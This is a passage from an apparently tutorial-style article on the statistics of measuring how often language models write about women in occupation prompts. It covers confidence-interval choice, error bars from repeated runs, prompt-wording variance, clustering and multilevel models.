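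In the 2024 version of their paper, Lum and colleagues used the normal approximation for their texts. They cited a rule of thumb that it works with at least ten positive and ten negative examples, and wrote that they "largely meet or surpass this standard". With 30 texts, an occupation meets it only if between 10 and 20 of the texts are about women, so the lawyer, with 21 women and 9 men, falls short. With 64 texts, the range is wider, from 16% to 84% women. Their variance formula contains p̂(1 − p̂), so an occupation whose texts are all about one gender adds nothing to the uncertainty they calculate. This makes the results for a heavily stereotyping model look misleadingly certain, because more of its occupations come out at 0 or 100%.

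*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, handles the same situation better. It also has 30 responses per condition and many frequencies at or near 0 and 100%, but it gives a Wilson interval for each. It also states that the intervals describe variation within one condition and, because the study uses only one scenario, do not support conclusions about others. An interval for "lawyer" likewise applies only to a single prompt.

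### How often the intervals contain the true share

A method's coverage is the proportion of its intervals that contain the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be about 95%. We can calculate it exactly for a given share by adding the binomial probabilities of the counts whose interval contains that share. With 30 texts and a true share of 50%, all four methods have a coverage of 95.7%. With a true share of 5%, the Wald interval's coverage is 78%, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval. Most of the Wald interval's misses occur in samples with no women.

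In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers should stop using the normal approximation for small evaluations of language models. Their paper is about accuracy on benchmarks, where each answer is right or wrong, but the same mathematics applies when each text is about a woman or a man. They drew 100 true values uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 data sets of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 in total, and they repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. They then checked how often each type of interval contained the true value.

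When samples were small, the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than their stated confidence level implies. Even with 100 data points, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended level at all sample sizes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. The researchers recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and show that either takes only a few lines of code. In their example from a real benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

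The coverage of 92.5%, instead of 95%, is an average over true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most of these lie in the middle, where the normal approximation works well. Gender shares tend to be close to 0 or 1, so the simulation average probably understates the problem for this kind of study. With 100 texts and a true share of 2%, the Wald interval's coverage is only 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold, but they say that it is hard to know in advance how many data points are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large samples. They worded their title to avoid suggesting a fixed cutoff, and a cutoff based on the number of texts alone wouldn't work for gender shares, since the approximation's error also depends on the share. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with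 Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example at 88%, with intervals whose widths correspond to about 300 texts. The Wald interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%. The endpoints differ by half a point, which would hardly affect anyone's conclusions.

Another objection to the Bayesian interval is that its uniform prior treats all values of p as equally plausible, which is odd if we already expect nearly all nurses in the texts to be women. Bowyer and colleagues tested the uniform prior when the true values clustered around one half or towards one end. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the effect faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. A prior that matched our expectations would give narrower intervals, but in a study of bias it would also build the expected stereotype into the result, so the uniform prior is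 easier to defend.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods and introduced evalstats, a free Python package that chooses an interval automatically. For yes-or-no data, Arawjo used twelve true shares between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of share and sample size. Seven of the shares are at most 10% or at least 90%, so this test is closer to the situation with gender shares.

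| Method | Coverage, n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

At 30 texts, about one in five Wald intervals misses the true share, when only one in twenty should. Some researchers replace 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which is meant for small samples. In Arawjo's simulations, this raised coverage at 30 texts to only 83.5%, because a larger multiplier cannot widen an interval whose standard error is zero.

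A method's worst case is its lowest coverage for any single combination of share and sample size. It matters here because a study of one occupation has one true share, so good average coverage over other shares is little help. Wilson's worst case was much better than the Bayesian interval's. Clopper–Pearson was the only one of the four main methods whose coverage never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. Clopper–Pearson suits a researcher who must guarantee the confidence level, and Wilson is the better choice for most other purposes.

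Evalstats uses the Wilson interval for single shares and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. Arawjo therefore largely agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about single shares, but they disagree about how to compare two models on the same items. For such comparisons, Arawjo found that the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 items and that a simpler formula has better worst-case coverage.

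### How many texts to generate

To plan a study, a researcher can choose a half-width h and solve the standard-error formula for the number of texts:

n = z² p(1 − p) / h²

The share isn't known in advance, so the safe choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a half-width of 5 percentage points, n = 0.9604 / 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 texts.

| Half-width | Texts per occupation | Total for 40 occupations | Total for 100 | Total for 400 |
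|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 3,880 | 9,700 | 38,800 |
| 5 points | 385 | 15,400 | 38,500 | 154,000 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 96,040 | 240,100 | 960,400 |

These totals are for one model and one prompt wording. The Wilson interval needs about four fewer texts per occupation at p = 0.5, which makes no practical difference.

These numbers refer to labelled texts, so if the labelling rule can assign a gender to only 80% of texts, getting 385 labelled ones takes about 480 requests. Lopsided occupations need fewer texts. At a share of 90%, 139 labelled texts are enough for a half-width of 5 points, and 865 are enough for 2 points. A researcher who plans for 90% but finds 60% will get a wider interval than intended.

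When a report covers many occupations, some of the intervals will probably miss the true share. Out of 40 independent 95% intervals, two will miss on average, and the probability that all 40 contain the true share is 13%. If one occupation in a long list looks surprising, generating a new batch of texts for it is an easy way to check the result. Measuring a change between two versions of a model takes more texts than estimating a single share equally precisely, because both shares have sampling error.

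How precise the interval should be depends on the question. A sample of 97 texts is plenty to find out whether a model writes nearly all of its carpenters as men, but even 385 are hardly enough to tell a share of 50% from one of 55%. The largest samples are worth collecting only if the labels are also good, because extra texts do not reduce labelling error.

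## What error bars from repeated runs show and what they leave out

Many researchers repeat the whole evaluation a few times, with the same prompts and settings but new random draws, and report the average followed by a "±" value. Three to five runs are common. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses five pieces of generated code per task. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three runs of each of two open models. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses more than most, with 25 texts per prompt.

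The number after the "±" can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. For the same five runs, the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

### Three meanings of "±"

Suppose a researcher runs an occupation prompt about a lawyer five times, with 30 stories per run, and counts 11, 17, 15, 18 and 14 women. The shares are 36.7%, 56.7%, 50.0%, 60.0% and 46.7%, with a mean of 50.0%. For k runs with shares xᵢ and mean x̄, the standard deviation across runs is

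s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1))

Dividing s by √k gives the standard error of the mean. A 95% interval extends t standard errors to either side of the mean. For five runs, t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is quite uncertain.

| Printed result | What the "±" is | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 ± 9.1 | Standard deviation | How far one run of 30 texts typically lies from the average |
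| 50.0 ± 4.1 | Standard error | How far the mean of five runs typically lies from the true share |
| 50.0 ± 11.3 | Half-width of a 95% interval | A range for the true share |

More runs shrink the standard error and the confidence interval but not the standard deviation. Error bars of one standard error or one standard deviation are not 95% confidence intervals. With five runs, the mean plus or minus one standard error contains the true value about 63% of the time, and the mean plus or minus one standard deviation about 91%. With three runs, the figures are 58% and 77%.

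Readers can easily mistake the standard deviation across repeated runs for the standard error of the mean. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports means with standard deviations over ten runs. On a maths competition with 30 problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 28.7 ± 4.8% and DeepScaleR, a version of it with further training, scored 37.0 ± 6.6%. A reader who takes these standard deviations for standard errors will calculate that the gap of 8.3 points is only one standard error and dismiss it. Dividing by √10 gives standard errors of 1.5 and 2.1 points, which makes the gap 3.2 standard errors. This is strong evidence that DeepScaleR does better on these 30 problems, but it doesn't show whether the model would do better on others, since all ten runs used the same ones.

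The opposite mistake, reading a standard error as a standard deviation, makes a result look too certain. A reader who does this with a standard error of 4.1 will divide by √5 a second time and get 1.8.

Hochlehnert and colleagues say which figure they print, but according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, papers are sometimes unclear about this. Under the checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), authors should name both the type of error bar and the source of variation it captures. One sentence is enough, as in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which specifies that its "±" values are standard deviations across random seeds, not standard errors.

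If a paper doesn't say whether its "±" figures are standard deviations or standard errors, the number of texts per run can help readers tell. Runs of 30 texts with a share near 50% should have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so "± 4" from five runs is more likely to be a standard error. A single such figure is weak evidence, because the standard deviation of five runs comes out at 4 or less about 6% of the time, but a whole column of them would be fairly conclusive.

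### Pooling the runs

Even a perfectly stable model would produce runs that differ as much as the lawyer's, which had 11 women in one and 18 in another. If the true share is 50%, the share of women in runs of 30 texts has a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points from chance alone. With 3,000 texts per run, the same model would look ten times as stable, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

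If every text is an independent draw with the same probability of being about a woman, five runs of 30 texts give the same information as one run of 150, and the researcher should pool them. The pooled count is 75 women in 150 texts, with an interval of about ±8 points. The interval from the run means is wider, ±11 points on average, because it is based on the spread of only five numbers rather than on the binomial formula. Its width also varies a lot, and would be between ±5 and ±17 points in nine out of ten studies like this one.

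| Runs of 30 texts | Multiplier t | Average half-width from run means | Half-width after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 20.1 points | 10.3 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 10.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 6.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 20 | 2.09 | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |

With three runs, the t interval is about twice as wide as necessary. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, and with that many, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

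Pooling also helps with lopsided occupations. If all five runs about a carpenter contain only men, the t interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. The pooled count is 0 women in 150 texts, which gives a Wilson interval from 0 to 2.5%. Unlike averaging the shares, pooling also gives each text the same weight when the runs have different numbers of labelled texts.

In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) treat relying on a single run as a flaw in itself, and they criticise earlier studies that used BBQ for it. BBQ is a question-answering test in which the model reads a short scene and says which of two people fits a description. In half of the test, the scene leaves the answer open and the correct choice is "unknown". FilBBQ is a Filipino version with 10,576 prompts, which they ran with 50 different seeds. It measures how often the answers follow a stereotype,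 on a scale from −1 to 1, and not how often a model writes about women.

For the stereotype that women are more emotional than men, scores from single runs ranged from −1 to 1. The means over 50 runs were 0.57 for one model and 0.22 for another. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that a single run can mislead, and they are clearly right for a single stereotype. But each stereotype has only 8 to 200 prompts, and a score based on a handful of answers will vary widely by chance. More answers per run would also have reduced the spread.

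The means appear without intervals, so readers get the impression of wild variation but can't tell how precise the means are. But on a scale from −1 to 1, scores with a mean of 0.22 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.98, so the standard error over 50 runs is at most 0.14. For the mean of 0.57, it is at most 0.12. Both models therefore lean towards the stereotype on average, although someone who saw only some of the second model's runs could easily have concluded otherwise.

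### When runs differ by more than chance

Pooling is right only if the probability stays the same from run to run. With n labelled texts in each of k runs and a pooled share p̂, a researcher can check this by comparing the observed variance with the binomial one:

X² = (k − 1)s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For five runs from a stable model, X² is about 4 on average and exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time. For the lawyer texts, X² is 4.0.

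Now suppose the five runs had contained 15, 14, 16, 24 and 25 women. The standard deviation is 17.5 percentage points and X² is 15.8. A stable model would produce an X² at least this large about 0.3% of the time. The jump after the third run suggests that the provider replaced the model under the same name without announcing it. The first three runs average 50% women and the last two 82%, so the pooled estimate of 62.7%, with an interval of 55% to 70%, describes neither version. The researcher should report the two groups of runs separately, with dates.

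Other causes are harder to see. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters with different hardware, and accuracy varied by up to 8%, even after they averaged over several seeds. If a researcher can't trace the extra spread, the interval from the run means is the better choice because it includes that spread. That interval still assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the conditions of interest.

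The check is weak with so few texts. If an update moved the true share from 50% to 60% after the third run, X² would exceed 9.5 only about 13% of the time, so passing the check is poor evidence that nothing changed. Too little spread is also a warning, because it can mean that the texts depend on each other, as with the many exact 12–12 splits in Claude's stories.

### Why temperature zero gives an error bar of zero

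At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so all 150 stories about the lawyer will be identical. If the story is about a woman, the paper can report "100 ± 0" for the share of women. But the researcher has observed only one distinct text, which reveals little about how often the model would write about women at its usual temperature.

A better formula, such as the Wilson interval, doesn't solve this. For 150 women in 150 texts, it gives a range of 97.5% to 100%, but it assumes 150 independent draws and there was only one. Small differences between the runs don't help either. If two tokens are almost equally likely, slight numerical shifts from the provider's batching may determine which one is chosen, and the resulting share reflects the batching more than the model's probabilities.

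Setting the temperature to zero lets a researcher isolate another source of variation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) kept Google's Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero and generated new test inputs with each of three seeds. For one gender concept, the measured advantage for women was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 percentage points with the three seeds. Across nine concepts, the average standard deviation was 0.64 points. The model's answers were fixed for any given input, so this spread came entirely from the inputs.

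### Training the model again

All the runs so far draw new texts from one finished model, so they can't show how the results might have differed if the developer had trained the model again with the same method. Training also involves chance, because the model's parameters start from random values and the training texts are presented in random order.

The classic demonstration is *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT, an early Google model that analyses text but doesn't write stories. The researchers trained BERT 25 times from scratch, changing only these two random factors. For each copy, they trained a small add-on program five times to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, then tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between the program's gender lean and US employment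 statistics.

The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the training seed, while accuracy stayed at 62.6 ± 1.2%. A researcher with only one copy could have reported almost no stereotype or a strong one, and the accuracy would not have revealed how much the result depended on the seed. Sellam and colleagues found that much of the spread came from BERT's own training seed and some from the add-on programs.

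They also showed that a difference can look more certain than it is when the error bar omits a source of variation. Training on texts with swapped pronouns gave an average correlation of 0.256 when done briefly at the end and 0.192 when done from the start. To test this difference, they repeatedly drew new samples from their data and counted how often it reversed. It reversed in 0.5% of samples when they redrew only the training seeds, in 5.3% when they redrew only the occupations, and in 13.2% when they redrew both. So the difference could well have been chance, even though it looked reliable across seeds.

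Later results for models that generate text are more mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The gender bias scores varied a lot, but the researchers suspect unreliable tests more than real differences between the models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten models of the largest size, which are still tiny by current standards, on pairs of sentences and counted how often each model found the stereotyped sentence more likely. For gender, the mean was 58.53%, with a standard deviation of 1.31 percentage points and a 95% interval for the mean of 57.78% to 59.31%. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the scores ranged from 46% to 65%. That part of the test has only 72 pairs, compared with 320 for gender, which fits the suspicion about unreliable tests.

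Chance also affects results when developers fine-tune a finished model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models with three seeds each. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate, but not gender shares. One model's scores for favouring one's own group were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its score on a general knowledge test was 0.51 every time. The t interval for the mean of those three bias scores runs from −0.86 to 1.23, which covers most of the scale and extends past its upper end.

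That is an extreme case, and Itzhak and colleagues describe the overall variation as moderate and conclude that the original training matters more than fine-tuning. Three training runs can be enough if the effect is large. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a bias measure based on a model's internal states differed by 0.38 between two fine-tuning datasets, with standard deviations across three seeds of 0.013 and 0.024.

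None of these studies counted women and men in generated stories, so how far a new training would move a gender share remains open. The arithmetic is clear, though. If trainings shift the true share with a standard deviation τ, and a researcher generates m texts from each of k trained models, the standard error of the average share is

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(km))

If τ = 5 points and p = 0.5, the standard error for 1,925 texts from one model is 5.1 points, and more texts cannot bring it below 5. Splitting the same number of texts evenly across five models, 385 from each, reduces the standard error to 2.5 points.

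### Matching the repetition to the claim

| Claim about the gender share | What to repeat | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| This model gives this share for this prompt | The request, at the temperature of interest | One text |
| This training method leads to this share | The training, with new seeds | One trained model |
| This service gives this share over several months | The evaluation, on different dates | One date |

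A claim about how the model writes about lawyers in general would also need different wordings of the prompt.

Most users of commercial models can't retrain them, so their results can support claims about a particular model but not about the method used to train it. But they can repeat the evaluation over time. Five runs on one afternoon provide little evidence of how the model will behave next month, no matter how many texts they contain. Spreading the same 150 requests over five months might reveal an update, and the model's version number and the date of each run would help the researcher find out when it happened.

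## How much the result depends on prompt wording and the choice of occupations

Generating more texts from one prompt reduces only the sampling error for that prompt. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a lawyer, first 30 times and then 3,000 times. The share of women in the 3,000 stories will be much closer to the model's true share for that prompt, but no closer to its share for "a nighttime tale" about a lawyer or for a bedtime story about an architect.

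### Splitting the variance into parts

Let p_ow be the model's true share of women for occupation o and wording w. We can write it as

p_ow = μ + a_o + b_w + c_ow

Here μ is the average over all the occupations and wordings of interest, and a_o is how far an occupation lies from that average. The term b_w is the shift that a wording causes in every occupation. The interaction c_ow covers wordings that affect some occupations more than others. For example, a prompt that mentions a uniform might raise the share of men among police officers but not among lawyers.

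Each term has a variance, called a variance component. If a study uses O occupations, W wordings and n texts for each combination, the variance of its average share is

σ_o²/O + σ_w²/W + σ_ow²/(OW) + σ_e²/(OWn)

where σ_e² is the average of p(1 − p), the sampling variance of a single text. An extra text per combination reduces only the last part. An extra wording reduces the wording, interaction and sampling parts, and an extra occupation reduces the occupation, interaction and sampling parts.

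The table uses assumed standard deviations of 30 percentage points between occupations, 5 between wordings and 10 for the interaction, and an assumed average share of 50%. Its middle columns show the four parts of the variance in squared percentage points.

| Occupations × wordings × texts | Total texts | Occupation | Wording | Interaction | Sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
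| 40 × 1 × 30 | 1,200 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.2 points |
| 40 × 1 × 300 | 12,000 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 7.1 points |
| 400 × 1 × 3 | 1,200 | 2.3 | 25.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 points |
| 40 × 10 × 3 | 1,200 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.1 points |
| 120 × 10 × 1 | 1,200 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 points |

Ten times as many texts barely change the standard error, while spreading the original 1,200 over more occupations and wordings halves it.

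No formula can estimate the wording component from data collected with a single wording, because the wording shifts the results for every occupation alike. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, makes the same point about repeated runs, that agreement between them is evidence only about the one prompt and model used.

The last design in the table has only one text per combination, so a researcher cannot separate the interaction from sampling noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single outputs can make sampling noise look like an effect of the prompt, and attributes 10–34% of the variance in its creative tasks to repeated sampling. A researcher can still estimate the average share from this design, but estimating the interaction and sampling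 variance separately takes at least two texts for some of the combinations.

Which components matter depends on the question. When a researcher compares nurses with lawyers, a wording effect that is the same for all occupations cancels out, but the interaction between wording and occupation does not.

### What happens when researchers change the prompt

Wording already affected results in older models. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) measured GPT-2's probabilities of "he" and "she" after 17 templates and averaged them over occupations. The gap between the two probabilities ranged from 0.006 after "The [occupation] wanted that" to 0.266 after "The [occupation] drove because", but much of this difference reflects how likely any pronoun is at that point in the sentence. The ratio of "he" to "she" varied less, from 1.5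 for "cried because" to 4.0 for "drove because", so changing the verb moved the male share from roughly 60% to 80%.

They then replaced the occupation in the templates with "person". Across four sizes of GPT-2, the average gap fell from between 0.14 and 0.18 to between 0.08 and 0.13. More than half of the gap therefore remained when the prompt named no occupation at all. Prompts that they built from Wikipedia sentences about occupations gave gaps of only 0.04 to 0.06. Alnegheimish and colleagues recommend such natural sentences, but say it would be risky to call one evaluation more accurate than another. (Part of this difference, too, could come from how likely a pronoun is.)

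Lum and colleagues wrote ten wordings for each of their three longer writing tasks and ten for the short next-word test, and ran them on the three Llama-2 models. The scores varied significantly more between wordings of the short test than between wordings of any one writing task. This is somewhat reassuring for studies of stories, although a few of the bedtime prompts, especially those with the phrase "nighttime tale", produced a quite different ordering of the occupations from the rest.

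Switching to a different writing task is a bigger change than rewording the prompt. Lum and colleagues ranked nine models by bias in each task and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over their three bias scores, the correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. But with only nine models, a single rank correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 0.8, so the rankings could still be fairly similar across tasks. It is safer to conclude, as Lum and colleagues do, that there is not enough evidence to use one task to predict another.

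Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show how the type of prompt can determine an audit's result. They generated 3,200 texts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The prompts described a Christian or Muslim woman or man in one of four occupations, and came in four families (job applications, stories, workplace incidents and memos from a human resources department), each with five paraphrases. They flagged a group if more than 5% of its texts contained any of twelve words, such as "emotional", "submissive" or "traditional".

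In the stories, the rates for the four groups ranged from 13.5% to 23%, so all four were over the limit. In the memos, they ranged from 0.5% to 4%, so none was. Sampling error does not explain a gap that large. It is less certain that all four groups are within the limit in the memos, because a rate of 4% in 200 texts has a Wilson interval of 2.0% to 7.7%, even if we treat the texts as independent. The highest group's rate also varied by chance, from 9.4% to 12.5%, when the prompts stayed the same and only the seed changed.

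A story has more occasions than a memo to call a street "quiet" or a meal "traditional", so the result does not show that the model is more prejudiced when it writes stories. Vladimirova and colleagues likewise attribute the differences to the kind of text each family of prompts calls for.

Changes after rewording are partly due to chance, so they should be compared with changes after repeating the same prompt. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) made this comparison in *BiAxisBias*, where eight models had to say whether they agreed with stereotypes. Three different wordings of the question produced at least one changed answer in 10.5% of cases, and three identical calls did so in 6.3%. The difference is 4.25 points, with an interval of 0.97 to 7.47. Wording therefore had an effect, but the 10.5% figure alone overstates it, because identical calls produced more than half as many changes. The calls were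 made at temperature zero, and identical calls would probably have differed more at a normal temperature.

Gan and colleagues also tested how best to distribute 200 responses per model among prompt templates. They measured the error of each small audit against the average over 360 of their 401 templates, which came from 18 conditions where the model had to give an explicit choice. Using one template for all 200 responses gave an average error of 10.63 points, and drawing the responses at random from all 360 templates reduced it to 1.86. The templates differ in task, role, perspective and tone as well as wording, so rewording a single request ten times would probably help less.

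*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* covers another choice in prompt design. A prompt can signal a user's race or gender through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for medical, legal and salary advice under eight conditions, including one without a cue, and ran each request five times. The range of the condition averages was 5 to 18 times the standard deviation between runs. For example, the share of users the model told to seek medical care ranged from 72% to 92% across conditions, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.3 percentage points.

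The factor of 5 to 18 overstates the effect of the cues because it compares a range with a standard deviation. The range of eight values from a bell curve is typically about 2.8 times their standard deviation, so comparing two standard deviations gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6. Even at that factor, repeating runs would miss most of the variation. The choice of cue reversed the direction of the measured gender difference in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice.

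The form of the question can matter even more. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, one Qwen model's preference was 0.02 on a scale up to 1 when it judged stereotyped and counter-stereotyped statements one at a time, and 0.74 when it had to choose between the two.

| Study | What it measured | Gender share? |
|---|---|---|
| Alnegheimish and colleagues | Probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word | Closely related |
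| Lum and colleagues | Women and men in generated texts | Yes |
| Vladimirova and colleagues | Stereotype words in texts about people of stated gender | No |
| Gan and colleagues | Agreement with stereotypes | No |
| *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* | Advice to users of different groups | No |
| *To Compare, or Not to Compare* | Preference for one group or stereotype over another | No |

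Only the work on Llama-2 measured how rewording prompts changes gender shares in whole texts, and those models date from 2023. Results for other bias scores make it likely that wording also affects gender shares in newer models, but estimating the size of that effect requires varying the prompts and measuring the shares.

### Why 1,200 texts can be worth only 95

Texts about the same occupation tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. If the first ten stories about a carpenter are all about men, the eleventh probably will be too, so it adds little to what we know about occupations in general.

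The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is the proportion of the total variance that lies between occupations, and also the correlation between two texts about the same occupation. At an overall share of 50%, two independent texts are about the same gender half the time, while two texts about the same occupation match 70% of the time if ρ = 0.4.

Let σ² be the variance of one text and N the total number of texts, with m per occupation. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of related texts. Each text has m − 1 partners from its own occupation, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ². The variance of the average share is therefore

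(σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With 40 occupations, 30 texts each and ρ = 0.4, it is

1 + 29 × 0.4 = 12.6

For a claim about occupations in general, the 1,200 texts give about as much precision as 95 independent texts (1,200 / 12.6), each about a different, randomly chosen occupation. At a share of 50%, the half-width of the 95% interval grows from 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points.

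A ρ of 0.4 is not extreme, since ρ would be one third if the shares for different occupations were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If a model nearly always picks the same gender for a given job, ρ is close to 1, and 1,200 texts about 40 occupations are equivalent to little more than 40 independent texts. Adding texts per occupation cannot fix this. Even with ρ = 0.4, an unlimited number of texts about 40 occupations is equivalent to only 40/0.4 = 100 independent ones. Spreading the 1,200 texts over 400 occupations, with three texts each, makes them equivalent to 667 independent texts and reduces the half-width to 3.8 points.

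The same limit applies to large studies. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* has 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 per model, all from one prompt wording. If ρ is 0.4, they give about as much information as 260 independent stories. For prompts that leave the gender open, the design of Gadhia and colleagues includes 40 narratives for each of 15 occupations, or 600 for every combination of model and temperature. At the same ρ, those 600 would give about as much information as 36 independent narratives.

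Researchers don't need to know ρ in advance, because they can calculate a clustered standard error from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for evaluations of language models:

(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different texts i and j from the same occupation. Each s is 1 for a woman or 0 for a man, and s̄ is the average. If texts about the same occupation tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When every occupation has the same number of texts, dividing the standard deviation of the occupations' shares by √O gives almost the same standard error.

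On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. In the example with 40 occupations, the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error is √12.6, or about 3.5. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes clustered standard errors when an evaluation samples the same item repeatedly.

### The cluster bootstrap

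The cluster bootstrap builds an interval by redrawing whole occupations. An ordinary bootstrap redraws single texts, which treats them as independent and makes the interval too narrow for a claim about occupations in general. For 40 occupations, the steps are:

1. Draw 40 occupations at random from the list, with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the texts for each occupation drawn, counting them twice if the occupation came up twice.
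3. Calculate the share of women in this new data set.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Use the 2.5% and 97.5% points as the ends of the interval.

If the study has several prompt wordings, the researcher can redraw both the occupations and the wordings in each round, and keep the texts for the drawn combinations. The interval then covers variation across occupations and across wordings. With only one wording, every round would draw the same one, so the interval cannot cover variation across wordings.

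The result also depends on how the researcher chose the occupations. Half the jobs on the list of Lum and colleagues have a female majority by design, but some draws of 40 from the whole list would contain, say, 26 such jobs. Drawing 20 from each half is better. If the model's share of women averages 75% in one half and 25% in the other, while ρ over the whole list is still 0.4, this reduces the half-width of the confidence interval from 10.0 points to 6.4.

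The cluster bootstrap works poorly with few clusters. Its intervals are about 12% too narrow with 15 occupations and about 4% too narrow with 40. For small lists, the shortcut that uses the standard deviation of the occupation shares is safer if the researcher replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 2.14 for 15 occupations.

### The multilevel logistic model

A multilevel model estimates the variance components directly. The researcher prepares a table with one row per text, containing the person's gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), the occupation and the wording. The model describes the log-odds of a woman as

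log(p_ow / (1 − p_ow)) = β + u_o + v_w + t_ow

Log-odds can take any value, so the share always stays between 0% and 100%, whatever the sum on the right is. The terms u_o, v_w and t_ow play the same roles as a_o, b_w and c_ow earlier. In the model, each set of terms follows a bell curve centered on zero. Software then finds the β and the three standard deviations that make the observed genders most probable.

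The researcher then converts the result back into a share. Converting β alone, with all other terms at zero, gives the share for a typical occupation, which is 73% for β = 1. The average share over all occupations is lower, because the conversion compresses differences near 100%. If the occupations have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale and wording has no effect, the average is about 65%. To calculate this average, the researcher simulates many occupations from the fitted bell curve, converts each to a share and averages the shares. Repeating this for many plausible values of β and the standard deviations gives an interval.

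The software may also report an intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, which does not belong in the design-effect formula. With a standard deviation of 2 on that scale and an average share of 50%, this correlation is 0.55, while the correlation between the texts themselves is 0.39.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend models of this family for AI benchmarks. They tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work. The statistical model needs more assumptions than simple averages, but it gives narrower intervals when it fits the data well.

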